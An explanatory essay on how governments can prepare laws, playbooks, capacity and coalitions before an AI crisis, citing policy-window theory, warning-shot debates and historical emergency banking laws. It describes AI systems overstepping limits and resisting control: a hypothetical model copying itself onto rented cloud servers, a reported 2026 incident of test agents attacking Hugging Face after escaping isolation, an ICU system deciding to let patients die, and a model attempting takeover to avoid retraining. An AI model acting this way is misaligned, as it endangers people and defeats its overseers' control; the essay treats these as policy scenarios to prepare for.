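# Preparing policy responses in advance for an AI crisis

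## What it means to prepare policy before an AI crisis

Preparing policy for an AI crisis means doing work in advance that a government would otherwise have to do during the crisis: drafting laws and agreements, deciding who takes charge, hiring people who understand the technology, and finding allies who will back a given response. Some researchers, advocates and officials want governments to start now, because they expect a crisis to make large changes possible only briefly, with little time to design them. Governments have long prepared this way for floods and epidemics, and a few have begun to do so for AI. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

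### What counts as an AI crisis

There is no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes an AI crisis. "Incident" is the broader term. The reporting scheme proposed in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) applies it to near misses and early precursors of harm, much as American nuclear regulators require reports of events that came nowhere near an accident. "Crisis" is better reserved for cases where grave harm is under way or close and ordinary procedure is too slow to deal with it. Applying that definition still requires a lot of judgement. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for when a government should raise an incident internationally and ask others to coordinate.

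Examples are more use than a definition here. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, sort possible crises by whether they begin with malicious use, malfunction or society's dependence on AI. Three cases cover most of what people have in mind:

- **Misuse.** A small group uses an AI model to help engineer a pathogen and releases it, or uses one to mount a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure. The AI does what its users ask.
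- **Loss of control.** An AI system operates outside human control and people cannot readily bring it back. Suppose that a model still under test at a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to notice, some agency has to own the problem, and someone needs the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off.
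- **Cascading failure.** Several large AI providers go down at once, and the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them stop working. Nobody has attacked anything and no system has escaped.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe an incident must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's strict definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser one, which requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A plan written for the strict definition would leave out many events that meet the looser one.

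A *warning shot* is an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself an irrecoverable catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts records a narrow sense of the term that covers only global catastrophes. The essay *Warning Shots* applies it to a much smaller event, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The looser sense is more useful for policy because an event can frighten legislators without killing anyone.

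### Why a crisis can open the way

The standard account of why disasters change policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three streams: the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals that specialists inside and outside government develop, and politics, which covers who is in office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the public mood to be. Occasionally a *policy window* opens, a short period in which someone can join the streams and a change that opponents had blocked becomes possible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, call the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs. They put time and money into showing that their favoured proposal solves the problem that has suddenly gained attention. Often a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm,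 has drawn the public and politicians to that problem. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a summary for campaigners, windows close when the crisis passes, a key person leaves, the problem seems fixed, or no single proposal emerges as the answer.

Nobody can tell in advance which events will have this effect. Thomas Birkland, who turned Kingdon's loose idea into something researchers could measure, writes only of *potential* focusing events. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, because experience of the problem had to build up first. They also argue that COVID-19 fit the concept poorly because it came on slowly and experts had expected it. An AI crisis that built up over months might fit no better.

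In Kingdon's terms, preparing means working on proposals and politics before the problem arrives. This work produces legal texts, operating plans, capacity and coalitions, which become useful at different times.

### Legal texts

A *contingency bill* is legislation that a government drafts in advance and introduces only if an emergency occurs. Government lawyers write it, and the public may never read it if the emergency never comes. A *stalled bill* is a proposal that its sponsors have made public but its opponents have blocked, until an event revives it. Legislators and their staff write it, often with outside groups. Unlike a contingency bill, it has usually drawn objections and amendments by the time the crisis comes.

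Diplomats can also draft agreements in advance. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons and had a full, American-led draft years before governments were ready to agree to it. For AI, the institute advises states to settle the scope, main obligations and means of enforcement early and to write the rest in modules, so that negotiators can pick the ones that suit the crisis that occurs.

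These drafts are of very little use on the first day of a crisis, because they have no legal force and officials can use only existing law. Officials need an *emergency power*, legal authority to act outside ordinary procedure for the duration of an emergency. Most such powers have a *trigger*, the finding or event that must occur before anyone may use them. Chatham House recommends powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions and let officials demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, with judicial limits and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Even then, somebody has to determine that the conditions have been met, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block action altogether.

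A willing legislature can pass a contingency bill within the first month of a crisis. The bill may include a *sunset clause*, which makes the law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Stalled bills and treaties more often take up to a year, because they need votes or signatures from people who have so far had reasons to refuse.

### Operating plans

A *playbook* is a written plan of who does what, and in what order, once a given kind of crisis begins. Emergency agencies, regulators and ministries write playbooks for governments. Frontier developers need their own because they run the AI systems involved. The central part of any playbook is the chain of command, which sets out who makes decisions and who carries them out.

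Playbooks are most useful on the first day of a crisis. When the WannaCry ransomware spread through Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, some hospital trusts shut down their own computers as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time, according to Chatham House. Naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance is one of the easiest remedies, and Mengesha and colleagues put it near the top of their list.

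The lead institution's next steps depend on the type of crisis. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance and quick to reset, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market. For adversarial cases, he proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks, each approved by someone with the authority to do so. In both cases, responders have to remove the threat before they relax containment, or the crisis will begin again. In a serious case, removing the threat and restoring whatever the shutdown broke could take up the first month. By the end of the first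 year, officials' main task with the playbook is to revise it based on what went wrong.

Officials can find faults in their plans before a real crisis by holding a *tabletop exercise*, a discussion-based rehearsal in which participants decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In an afternoon, they may discover that two agencies each assumed the other would call the cloud company.

### Capacity

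Plans and powers are no use without the capacity to carry them out. This means staff with technical knowledge, channels for companies to report problems, and tools for finding, tracing and stopping an AI system. Governments have to pay for much of this capacity. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, supply some of the expertise, and developers have to build shutdown mechanisms into their products.

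Reporting is the most advanced piece. Zhang and colleagues set out the deadlines:

| Instrument | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 24 hours, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

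So even where these rules apply, the first official report may not arrive until after the first day. A report also helps only if the office that receives it can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues object that such laws depend on a recipient that can work out the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage, but do not provide for one.

In their own pilot study, the researchers tried to find out what that recipient would need. They listed 65 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a set of severe scenarios. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 in time. Existing institutions could absorb part of the shock from AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, but much less of it in loss-of-control scenarios, some of which required as many as 12 of the 13 abilities at once. These are the researchers' own judgements, at most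 two per item, and they call the numbers illustrative. It is still plausible that if a response needs a dozen abilities together, a government with nine of them may be hardly better off than one with none.

Over the month after the first day, the work shifts to forensics, as investigators try to establish what happened and who or what caused it. Their findings matter for preventing a repeat and for any later argument about the law. Over a year, a government can hire and train people it lacked at the start, who arrive too late for the emergency but can enforce new rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a rough checklist of a country's preparedness: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements to coordinate, whether they have run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether anyone publishes reviews after incidents.

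### Coalitions

A coalition here is a group of people and organisations that have agreed before a crisis on what they will support when it comes. Within a country, advocacy groups and legislators build coalitions, sometimes with companies that prefer one national rule to many local ones. Between countries, coalitions are built by diplomats and technical experts, who need to know whom to call.

On the first day, a coalition can offer a shared account of what has happened. This matters because rival accounts appear at once, and the one that takes hold limits the remedies people will consider. DeLeo and colleagues describe how, on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the others. They cite American school shootings, which seize attention but seldom change the law. During the first month, the coalition has to find sponsors and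 votes for a particular text while the window is open. In the first year, it has to keep the reform from coming undone. Chatham House emphasizes this stage, arguing that reforms last only where enough of the important players develop an interest in keeping them.

### Managing the emergency and changing the rules

Preparing policy for an AI crisis involves two different jobs, planning the emergency response and planning the lasting reforms that follow. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries pumped money into frozen markets, guaranteed banks and bailed some of them out. The lasting changes to how banks operate came afterwards, in the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the international capital rules called Basel III. Chatham House notes that people still disagree about how well the response worked, but not about the scale of the reforms.

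Emergency management needs authority that already exists and people who have rehearsed using it. Its measures should be narrow and easy to reverse, because officials will be acting on poor information. Reform needs legislative text that can withstand hostile scrutiny, a coalition to support it, and some agreement about what caused the disaster. Investigators may need many months to establish a cause, and the chance to pass reforms may have gone by then, so reformers are tempted to legislate on a first guess or to introduce a bill they wrote for some other reason.

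A government can succeed at responding to an AI crisis but fail to pass new laws, or the reverse. An excellent response plan might contain an incident so quickly that the public never demands legislation, while a poor response might create irresistible pressure to pass a bill that had been stalled for years. A sunset clause is one of the few devices that connect crisis response with longer-term lawmaking, because it lets legislators act quickly but requires them to decide again later, when they know more.

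Preparing policy in advance is worthwhile if it improves what governments enact or do, compared with what would have happened without it. Counting the laws that follow disasters will not show this. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster is no evidence that anyone has learned from it; many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. Some would have passed even if no draft had been ready, and a draft prepared in advance can still be bad policy.

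## The argument for preparing and the objections to it

The argument for preparing runs in five steps:

1. A serious AI crisis will probably come before an irrecoverable catastrophe.
2. The crisis will open a policy window.
3. The window will be short.
4. People under pressure take up proposals that already exist.
5. So the proposals available when the window opens decide what governments do.

The first four are claims about the world, and each could be false. The last is a conclusion that follows only if having a proposal ready matters more than who is in power, who is lobbying and what kind of crisis occurs.

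### Where the argument comes from

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument for preparing in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage, in which he blames inertia for keeping bad arrangements in place, above all in government, and claims that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change. When one comes, he writes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible. The method works equally well for ideas one dislikes. Friedman wanted freer markets, and the writer Naomi Klein later attacked free-market reformers for exploiting crises in this way.

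People worried about AI have used the same argument to support policies that currently have no chance of being adopted. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* considers a worldwide moratorium that governments would enforce, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The essay concedes that nobody would adopt it tomorrow, but argues that political sentiment could change very quickly if an AI system badly frightened American and Chinese officials. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts expected that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, to make policymakers act. A column in The Progressive in April 2026 called for more modest preparations, with legislation already drafted and legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system already settled. It complained that the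 Californian and New York laws deal with routine oversight and give no one a job in an emergency.

Some people who work on AI policy compare the moment they are preparing for to February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over politics everywhere. They argue that nobody has time to think once that happens, so people fall back on what they already know. Ben Bernanke, for example, who ran the US Federal Reserve in 2008, had spent years studying financial panics as an academic. They propose that every AI organisation pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely to make AI the top issue in national politics, write a checklist of specific tasks for each, and revise it twice a year. The organisation would then ask what it will wish it had done by the day the crisis begins. If the checklist includes phoning a congressional committee's staff and nobody in the organisation knows them, it would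 start getting to know them this month. The proposal's supporters also warn that a group that declares a crisis too early damages everyone else's credibility. Fear of doing that will probably make most groups start late.

Others want people worried about AI to agree in advance on a playbook for the day after a disaster. They fear that without one, legislators will waste the opportunity or pass a law that sounds good but does harm. One possible example is a law that strictly limits the release of AI models but lets companies train them at full speed. Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether such a law would do harm, because limits on release would also reduce companies' income and leave them less money for training.

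Chatham House's argument is more guarded. Wilkinson and colleagues claim that crises often produce rules of some kind, without claiming that those rules will be good, and that unprepared countries will have to live with rules that others write.

### Whether a crisis comes before a catastrophe

Early writing on AI risk mostly assumed that no useful warning would come. Everything would seem fine until an AI system was strong enough to win, and by then it would be too late to prepare. If that is right, all the work has to come before any crisis, and a plan for using the crisis is pointless.

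*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from early 2026, gives several reasons to think a warning is more likely than it once looked. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expected to lose its present goals might make a clumsy attempt to take control while it still had them. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one could overestimate itself and fail in public. And progress might stall for a while at a level where systems can do serious damage but cannot take control. The essay concludes only that the chance of a warning is not trivial. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, readers remarked that the essay had described this sort of event.

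*Against Wake-Up Calls*, by Anton Leicht, makes the best-developed case against relying on a warning. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects safeguards to get good enough to stop amateurs. The people who get past them will then be determined and well funded, and may do correspondingly greater harm. In that case, the first disaster would be huge, with no smaller ones before it to learn from. He also expects near-misses to have almost no political effect, since a test that catches a dangerous model before release rarely makes the news. Some harms may never take the form of a single event. If AI gradually removes entry-level jobs, each year's graduates will find slightly fewer openings than the last, but no particular month will be bad enough to force a vote.

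Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of AI much more capable than humans, raise a related doubt in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to being able to destroy the world would not destroy a tenth of it, so any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak system and may teach them little about stronger ones.

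The events of 2026 count against the most pessimistic version of this view. On Leicht's account, the Hugging Face attack should have passed with little notice because it killed nobody, but it made national news and provoked immediate calls for regulation. Some warning has come before catastrophe, but it is much less clear that a warning of this size is enough to make a legislature act, or that a larger one will come in time.

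### Whether a crisis opens a window

A disaster changes AI policy only if people connect it with AI while they are still angry, and Leicht thinks they often won't. If hackers use an AI model to plan an attack on a power grid, it will look much like any other cyberattack. People will first ask why the grid failed, and the natural response will be to tighten security at power companies. The delay could be worse for an engineered pathogen. Leicht says serious public discussion of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began only years after the outbreak.

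Holly Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it. Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In her imagined example, several thousand patients die after an AI system that runs the machines in intensive-care units decides that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, most of the public has settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

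*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from mid-2026, lists the conditions an event must meet to produce an effective response. It must be likely to happen, early enough to matter, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and someone must have a response ready. A pandemic that began with AI would be extremely shocking, but investigators might never trace it to AI, and governments would want more AI to develop vaccines. People would be more likely to blame AI for an attack on infrastructure, because the speed of the attack would show that AI agents were involved. Even then, the most likely result is a rush to buy AI for defence.

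The same essay compares two cyberattacks that involved no AI. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 a ransomware gang locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in. The size of the reaction depended on how many ordinary people's daily lives were disrupted, and very little on how clever the attack was.

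*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites an older study in which sceptics about AI risk imagined a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They raised their estimate of the risk of extinction only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This is weaker evidence against a strong policy response than it seems, because a legislator can think extinction very unlikely and still vote for strict rules after 100,000 deaths.

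Once an event has people's attention, Wilkinson and colleagues identify four factors that affect whether governments act on it:

- **Framing:** whether people see an isolated failure or a shared danger that calls for an exceptional response.
- **Legitimate authority:** whether someone can make decisions quickly and others accept their right to do so.
- **Existing pathways:** whether there are already laws, forums or procedures through which to act.
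- **Aligned incentives:** whether enough of the important players gain from keeping the change.

They compare three crises to show how the factors work.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Experts understood how bank failures spread and shared a diagnosis | A random attack that hit hospitals and drew worldwide condemnation | Countries disputed the origin, and expertise became partisan |
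| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers | Britain's new cyber agency had technical credibility | The World Health Organization could not enforce anything |
| Pathways | Central banks and the G20 already existed | Informal contacts worked within Britain; no international body had jurisdiction | International procedures existed, but each country went its own way |
| Incentives | All the major economies suffered at once | Victims were random and the fix was fairly simple | Countries competed for vaccines and blamed each other |
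| Lasting change | New banking rules and a Financial Stability Board | Central co-ordination of cyber emergencies in Britain, little abroad | Little durable international machinery |

Three cases cannot show which factor mattered most, especially when the researchers knew how each one ended before they chose the factors. WannaCry is also a questionable example of success, because it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and the lasting reforms were mainly British. The comparison is more convincing as a warning about the kind of crisis to expect. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments co-operate least when the origins of a crisis are disputed, the experts are distrusted and there is a specific party to blame. An AI disaster that began inside one American or Chinese company could easily meet all three conditions.

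Arguments over how to describe a crisis start quickly. The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports her view that the models were carrying out a task OpenAI had given them, with access OpenAI had provided. An article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI had turned the crisis to its advantage, because a frightening account of what its models can do also advertises them.

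These objections weaken the idea that a crisis alone will persuade people, but they leave a case for another kind of preparation. Leicht wants more capacity to identify AI's part in a disaster while people are still paying attention, and Elmore wants the public to understand the risks before anything happens. Both take years of advance work, and without either, a ready bill might seem irrelevant to everyone.

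### How long the window stays open

The Substack writer gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that campaigners on AI have reason to hurry because AI systems may become far more dangerous between one attempt to pass a policy and the next. On most other issues, campaigners can lose a vote and try again over several elections, because the danger stays roughly the same in the meantime.

Leicht thinks time is short for a different reason. He suspects that the first big shock has the most influence, because that is when politicians who have never thought about AI call in their staff and decide where they stand. By the next shock, parties have taken sides and laws are in place. If the first shock concerns something marginal, such as a faked video that moves the stock market, the best opportunity to shape policy may be wasted on it.

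Governments have not always responded quickly to crises. The New Deal began more than three years after the stock market crash of 1929. In one of gabsherm's own examples, the SolarWinds hack of American government networks came to light in 2020 and Congress passed the resulting law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, which left enough time to draft a bill from scratch.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird proposes that Congress use this slack to set up a bipartisan commission, with members from government and industry, to work out what to do about the present alarm. She cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. Unlike a policy drafted in advance, a commission can take account of the crisis that actually happened. But it cannot help in the first weeks, and others may pass something else while it deliberates.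 Baird also wants some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside AI companies. The claim that policy windows are short is therefore strongest for emergency measures and weakest for permanent rules, which there may be time to think through.

### Whether officials reach for what exists

gabsherm makes the strongest claim here, that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on proposals already written, relationships already built and people already trusted. In the SolarWinds case, an official commission had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the hack became public, and the 2022 law drew heavily on them. The other two examples are the American surveillance law of 2001 and the bank rescue of 2008, which built on texts or ideas that officials already had.

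All three proposals came from inside government or from people closely connected to it, as gabsherm acknowledges. They show that officials use familiar drafts from people they trust. A draft from an advocacy group might not fare as well, and model bills posted on a website may have no effect. gabsherm therefore advises spending years getting to know legislative staff and keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation.

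Ready proposals can also go unused, even after a crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some biosecurity experts had worried for years about lax laboratories and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world then had a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory. It is hard to imagine a better opportunity for a ban, and a ban would have affected few researchers. Yet as of August 2025 the research continued almost everywhere, though the United States was moving to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that reform may even have become harder because the subject is now partisan.

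Their opposite example is Iraq. Some members of the US government already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein in 2001, and the September 11 attacks gave them the chance, although the attackers had been based mainly in Afghanistan. As the argument for preparing predicts, officials used an existing plan, but it had almost nothing to do with the crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this as grounds for hope, since politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. It could equally be a reason to fear ready plans, because people under pressure may choose a plan that is familiar and has powerful supporters even if it fits the problem poorly.

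### Whether the available proposals decide the outcome

Even if officials do turn to existing proposals in a crisis, a prepared group gets its way only if its proposal beats the others, and the AI industry is better equipped than its critics. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI in the United States, along with hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. According to Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), the news site Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies were privately rehearsing for a public revolt after a disaster and wanted to help shape the legislation that would follow.

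AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the leading AI companies in effect wrote the policy response after OpenAI's agents escaped from a badly isolated test environment. In September 2026 the companies called for audits, testing standards and outside evaluators. The commentary objects that none of these would have fixed the poor isolation, and that large companies can afford compliance departments while small rivals cannot. But the charge that the companies wrote the response goes too far, because OpenAI had been fighting at least some of the proposals on offer. By the same account, it dropped its opposition to four Californian bills that week, and the governor signed two of them.

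If competing groups all have drafts, having one is no longer an advantage, and much of their effort cancels out. But a group that doesn't prepare gives its opponents the advantage, so the more they prepare, the more reason it has to do the same.

The remaining difficulty is that the crisis may not match the plan. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France completed along its German border in the 1930s. The French had heeded the warning and prepared extensively for the last war, but in 1940 the German army went around the fortifications through the Ardennes. AI policy could fail in a similar way. Developers try hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the harm that does occur may be an ordinary one that safety campaigners never planned for. The crisis might also be unemployment, which Leicht says in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* could upend national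 politics even on a small scale. Politicians would then call the unions and the employers, and might not think to call the people with plans for runaway AI.

There are several replies. Drafters can write policies in modules and use the parts that fit the crisis, as Chatham House recommends for treaties. Leicht himself suggests alliances with unions and with campaigners on present-day harms, so that some member of the coalition is relevant whichever crisis comes. Elmore would teach the public a general attitude to AI risk and avoid specific scenarios, which people mistake for predictions. Those who recommend the February 2020 checklist expect to guess wrong about the crisis but think an imperfect plan is better than none.

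That last reply is plausible for some kinds of preparation and much less so for others. A list of people to phone, or a good relationship with a committee's staff, is useful in nearly any emergency, but a detailed licensing bill for large AI models is useful only if those models were the problem. If they were not, the bill's sponsors will be tempted to claim that they were.

### What a ready draft is worth

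A simple calculation helps to show where people disagree. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a window opens in the next few years, and that having a text ready would then raise the chance of a good law by 15 percentage points. It would also raise the chance of a harmful law by 5 points, because a draft can be wrong, or legislators can amend it badly in a hurry. Let *G* be the damage that the good law prevents and *H* the damage that the harmful law does. The expected gain from having the text is

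0.30 × (0.15 × *G* − 0.05 × *H*).

If a draft is three times as likely to help as to hurt, it is worth having only if the damage a harmful law would do (*H*) is less than three times the damage a good one would prevent (*G*), leaving aside the cost of drafting. If *H* is four times *G*, it is better to have no draft.

The table varies the assumptions. The last column sets both *G* and *H* at 100 units.

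| Chance of a window | Change in chance of a good law | Change in chance of a harmful law | Worth having if *H* is below | Expected gain (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +15 points | +5 points | 3 × *G* | 3.0 |
| 10% | +15 points | +5 points | 3 × *G* | 1.0 |
| 30% | +15 points | +10 points | 1.5 × *G* | 1.5 |
| 30% | +5 points | +5 points | 1 × *G* | 0 |
| 30% | +15 points | −5 points | any value | 6.0 |

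The chance of a window affects the size of the gain from preparing but not whether there is one. Doubting that a crisis will come is therefore a reason to spend less on preparing, but not to think a draft would do harm. The serious worry is that a draft will fit the crisis badly or give officials sweeping powers, which raises the number in the third column and can make preparing do more harm than good. A sunset clause reduces this risk. If it halves the damage from a harmful law without reducing the benefits of a good one, the threshold in the first row rises from three times *G* to six times *G*.

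In the last row, the draft makes a harmful law less likely. That could happen if legislators are going to pass something anyway and would otherwise pass somebody else's worse bill. This is the most favourable case for preparing, and it should appeal to people who expect governments to act badly in a panic. But it assumes that they can tell the better bill from the worse one, and the dispute over limiting releases shows how hard that can be even among allies.

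### Whether waiting costs too much

Drafting takes time that the people who would do it could spend on other work. Leicht warns that many groups excuse proposals that have no chance at present by promising that a wake-up call will come, when today may be the best opportunity they ever get. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches the same conclusion because it estimates that a warning is unlikely to work, and it urges governments to act now.

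Rob Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that plenty can be done without a crisis. He thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate in the US Congress elected in November 2026. A presidential veto is the harder obstacle, since overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, but he expects some narrower measures to attract that much support. He is fairly confident about requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft and tightening chip export controls, and less confident about whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting.

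The invented numbers can be extended to this choice. Suppose the same staff could instead work on a bill in the current Congress and raise its chance of passing by 2 points. If that law is also worth 100 units, their effort is worth 2. Preparing for a crisis is worth 3 units if the chance of a window is 30%, but only 1 if it is 10%, and the two options are equal at 20%. Once the staff have an alternative, the case for preparing therefore depends heavily on how likely a window is. The comparison probably overstates the relative value of preparing, because it leaves out the possibility that a law passed today would prevent the disaster.

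Elmore denies that there is much of a choice to make between preparing for a crisis and pushing for policy now. In her view, what makes a crisis useful is the ordinary work of persuading people, which campaigners should be doing anyway. A reader who replied to her partly disagreed, arguing that someone who expects policy windows would push less hard today. They would hold some proposals back, avoid saying things that would damage their credibility later, and build relationships with officials without yet asking them for much.

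The conflict is real but limited. A bill that is introduced now and fails still leaves behind a draft and staff who remember it. Relationships with officials and the ability to trace a disaster to its cause are useful whether or not a crisis comes. Despite his scepticism, Leicht subtitled a January 2026 essay "Narrow windows worth preparing for". Only preparation with no other use, such as a contingency bill held back for a crisis or a checklist for a single scenario, has to be justified by the odds of a crisis.

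## Emergency laws that governments had drafted in advance

Governments seldom publish a contingency bill before they need it, so in most of the cases available to study, the emergency came and the draft became law. Drafts that were never used and were then forgotten are missing, which probably makes this kind of preparation look better than it is.

There are useful records of three cases: the American banking law of March 1933, the American bank rescue of 2008 and Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020. Only Britain had a full bill ready. In 2008 the US Treasury had a memo, and in 1933 it had a legal precedent and some experienced officials.

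### The Emergency Banking Act of 1933

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in his state to stop one Detroit bank from failing. The closure convinced depositors elsewhere that their own banks were unsafe. They withdrew so much cash that by 4 March every state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals.

According to Financial History (2023), many of President Herbert Hoover's advisers already wanted him to close all the country's banks at once. Hoover refused to act unless Franklin Roosevelt, who had beaten him in the November election, publicly endorsed the closure, and Roosevelt did not. The closure was delayed until Roosevelt took office on 4 March. He announced it the next day, and Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March.

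*Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) gives the fullest explanation of why the Act worked. The new Treasury secretary, William Woodin, asked his predecessor, Ogden Mills, to stay on and help write it. On this account, the new administration inherited people who knew the problem and a law they could copy, more than a finished bill.

The law they copied addressed a shortage of gold at the Federal Reserve. Banks facing runs needed cash from the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, which had to hold gold worth 40% of the notes they issued. By 3 March the New York Reserve Bank's gold had fallen to 24% of its notes. The Act let the Reserve Banks issue a second kind of note, backed not by gold but by government bonds or by the loans and other assets that ordinary banks already owned. A bank with good loans but no cash could exchange the loans for these notes and pay every depositor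 who asked.

Roosevelt's advisers took this idea from the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, an emergency measure that Congress had passed in 1908, after the panic of 1907, to prepare for future panics. A sunset clause would have ended the law on 30 June 1914, but Congress extended it for a year, only because the new Federal Reserve was still organising itself. When the outbreak of war in Europe threatened another panic in August 1914, about a month after the original expiry date, the Treasury used the law to issue about $386 million in emergency currency.

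In 1933, nobody had prepared a way to protect the Reserve Banks from losses on their emergency lending. Each Reserve Bank could still turn down a bank's loans as too risky, and a cautious Reserve Bank might have let a reopened bank fail. On 11 March, two days after the Act passed, Woodin sent the New York Reserve Bank a telegram quoting Roosevelt's promise to ask Congress to cover any losses. Silber argues that the Act and this promise together amounted to unlimited insurance of every deposit in the reopened banks. The public didn't know about the telegram, but newspapers were already reporting that the new law looked like a guarantee.

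Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and people queued to put their money back. By the end of the month they had returned about two-thirds of the $1.78 billion they had withdrawn since early February, so the banks needed little of the new currency. Share prices rose by 15.34% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure.

Economists disagree about how much of this was due to the Act. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore credit the recovery in share prices to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar, and Wigmore doubts that officials could have told sound banks from unsound ones in a week. Silber replies that the jump on 15 March came before that commitment. But the jump was barely statistically significant, and it came three days after Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio, so the effect of the law can't be separated from that of the speech. The returning cash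 is stronger evidence that people trusted the banks again. But on 12 April, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In *The Financial Crisis*, Swagel (2009) describes the crisis from inside the US Treasury, where he was a senior official. The Treasury lacked legal authority for some of the measures that might have steadied the markets, Congress was reluctant to grant it, and there was little time to argue during a panic. Treasury officials also saw the danger in rising home repossessions, but they could arrange only limited help for borrowers because voters would not accept public money going to people who had borrowed irresponsibly.

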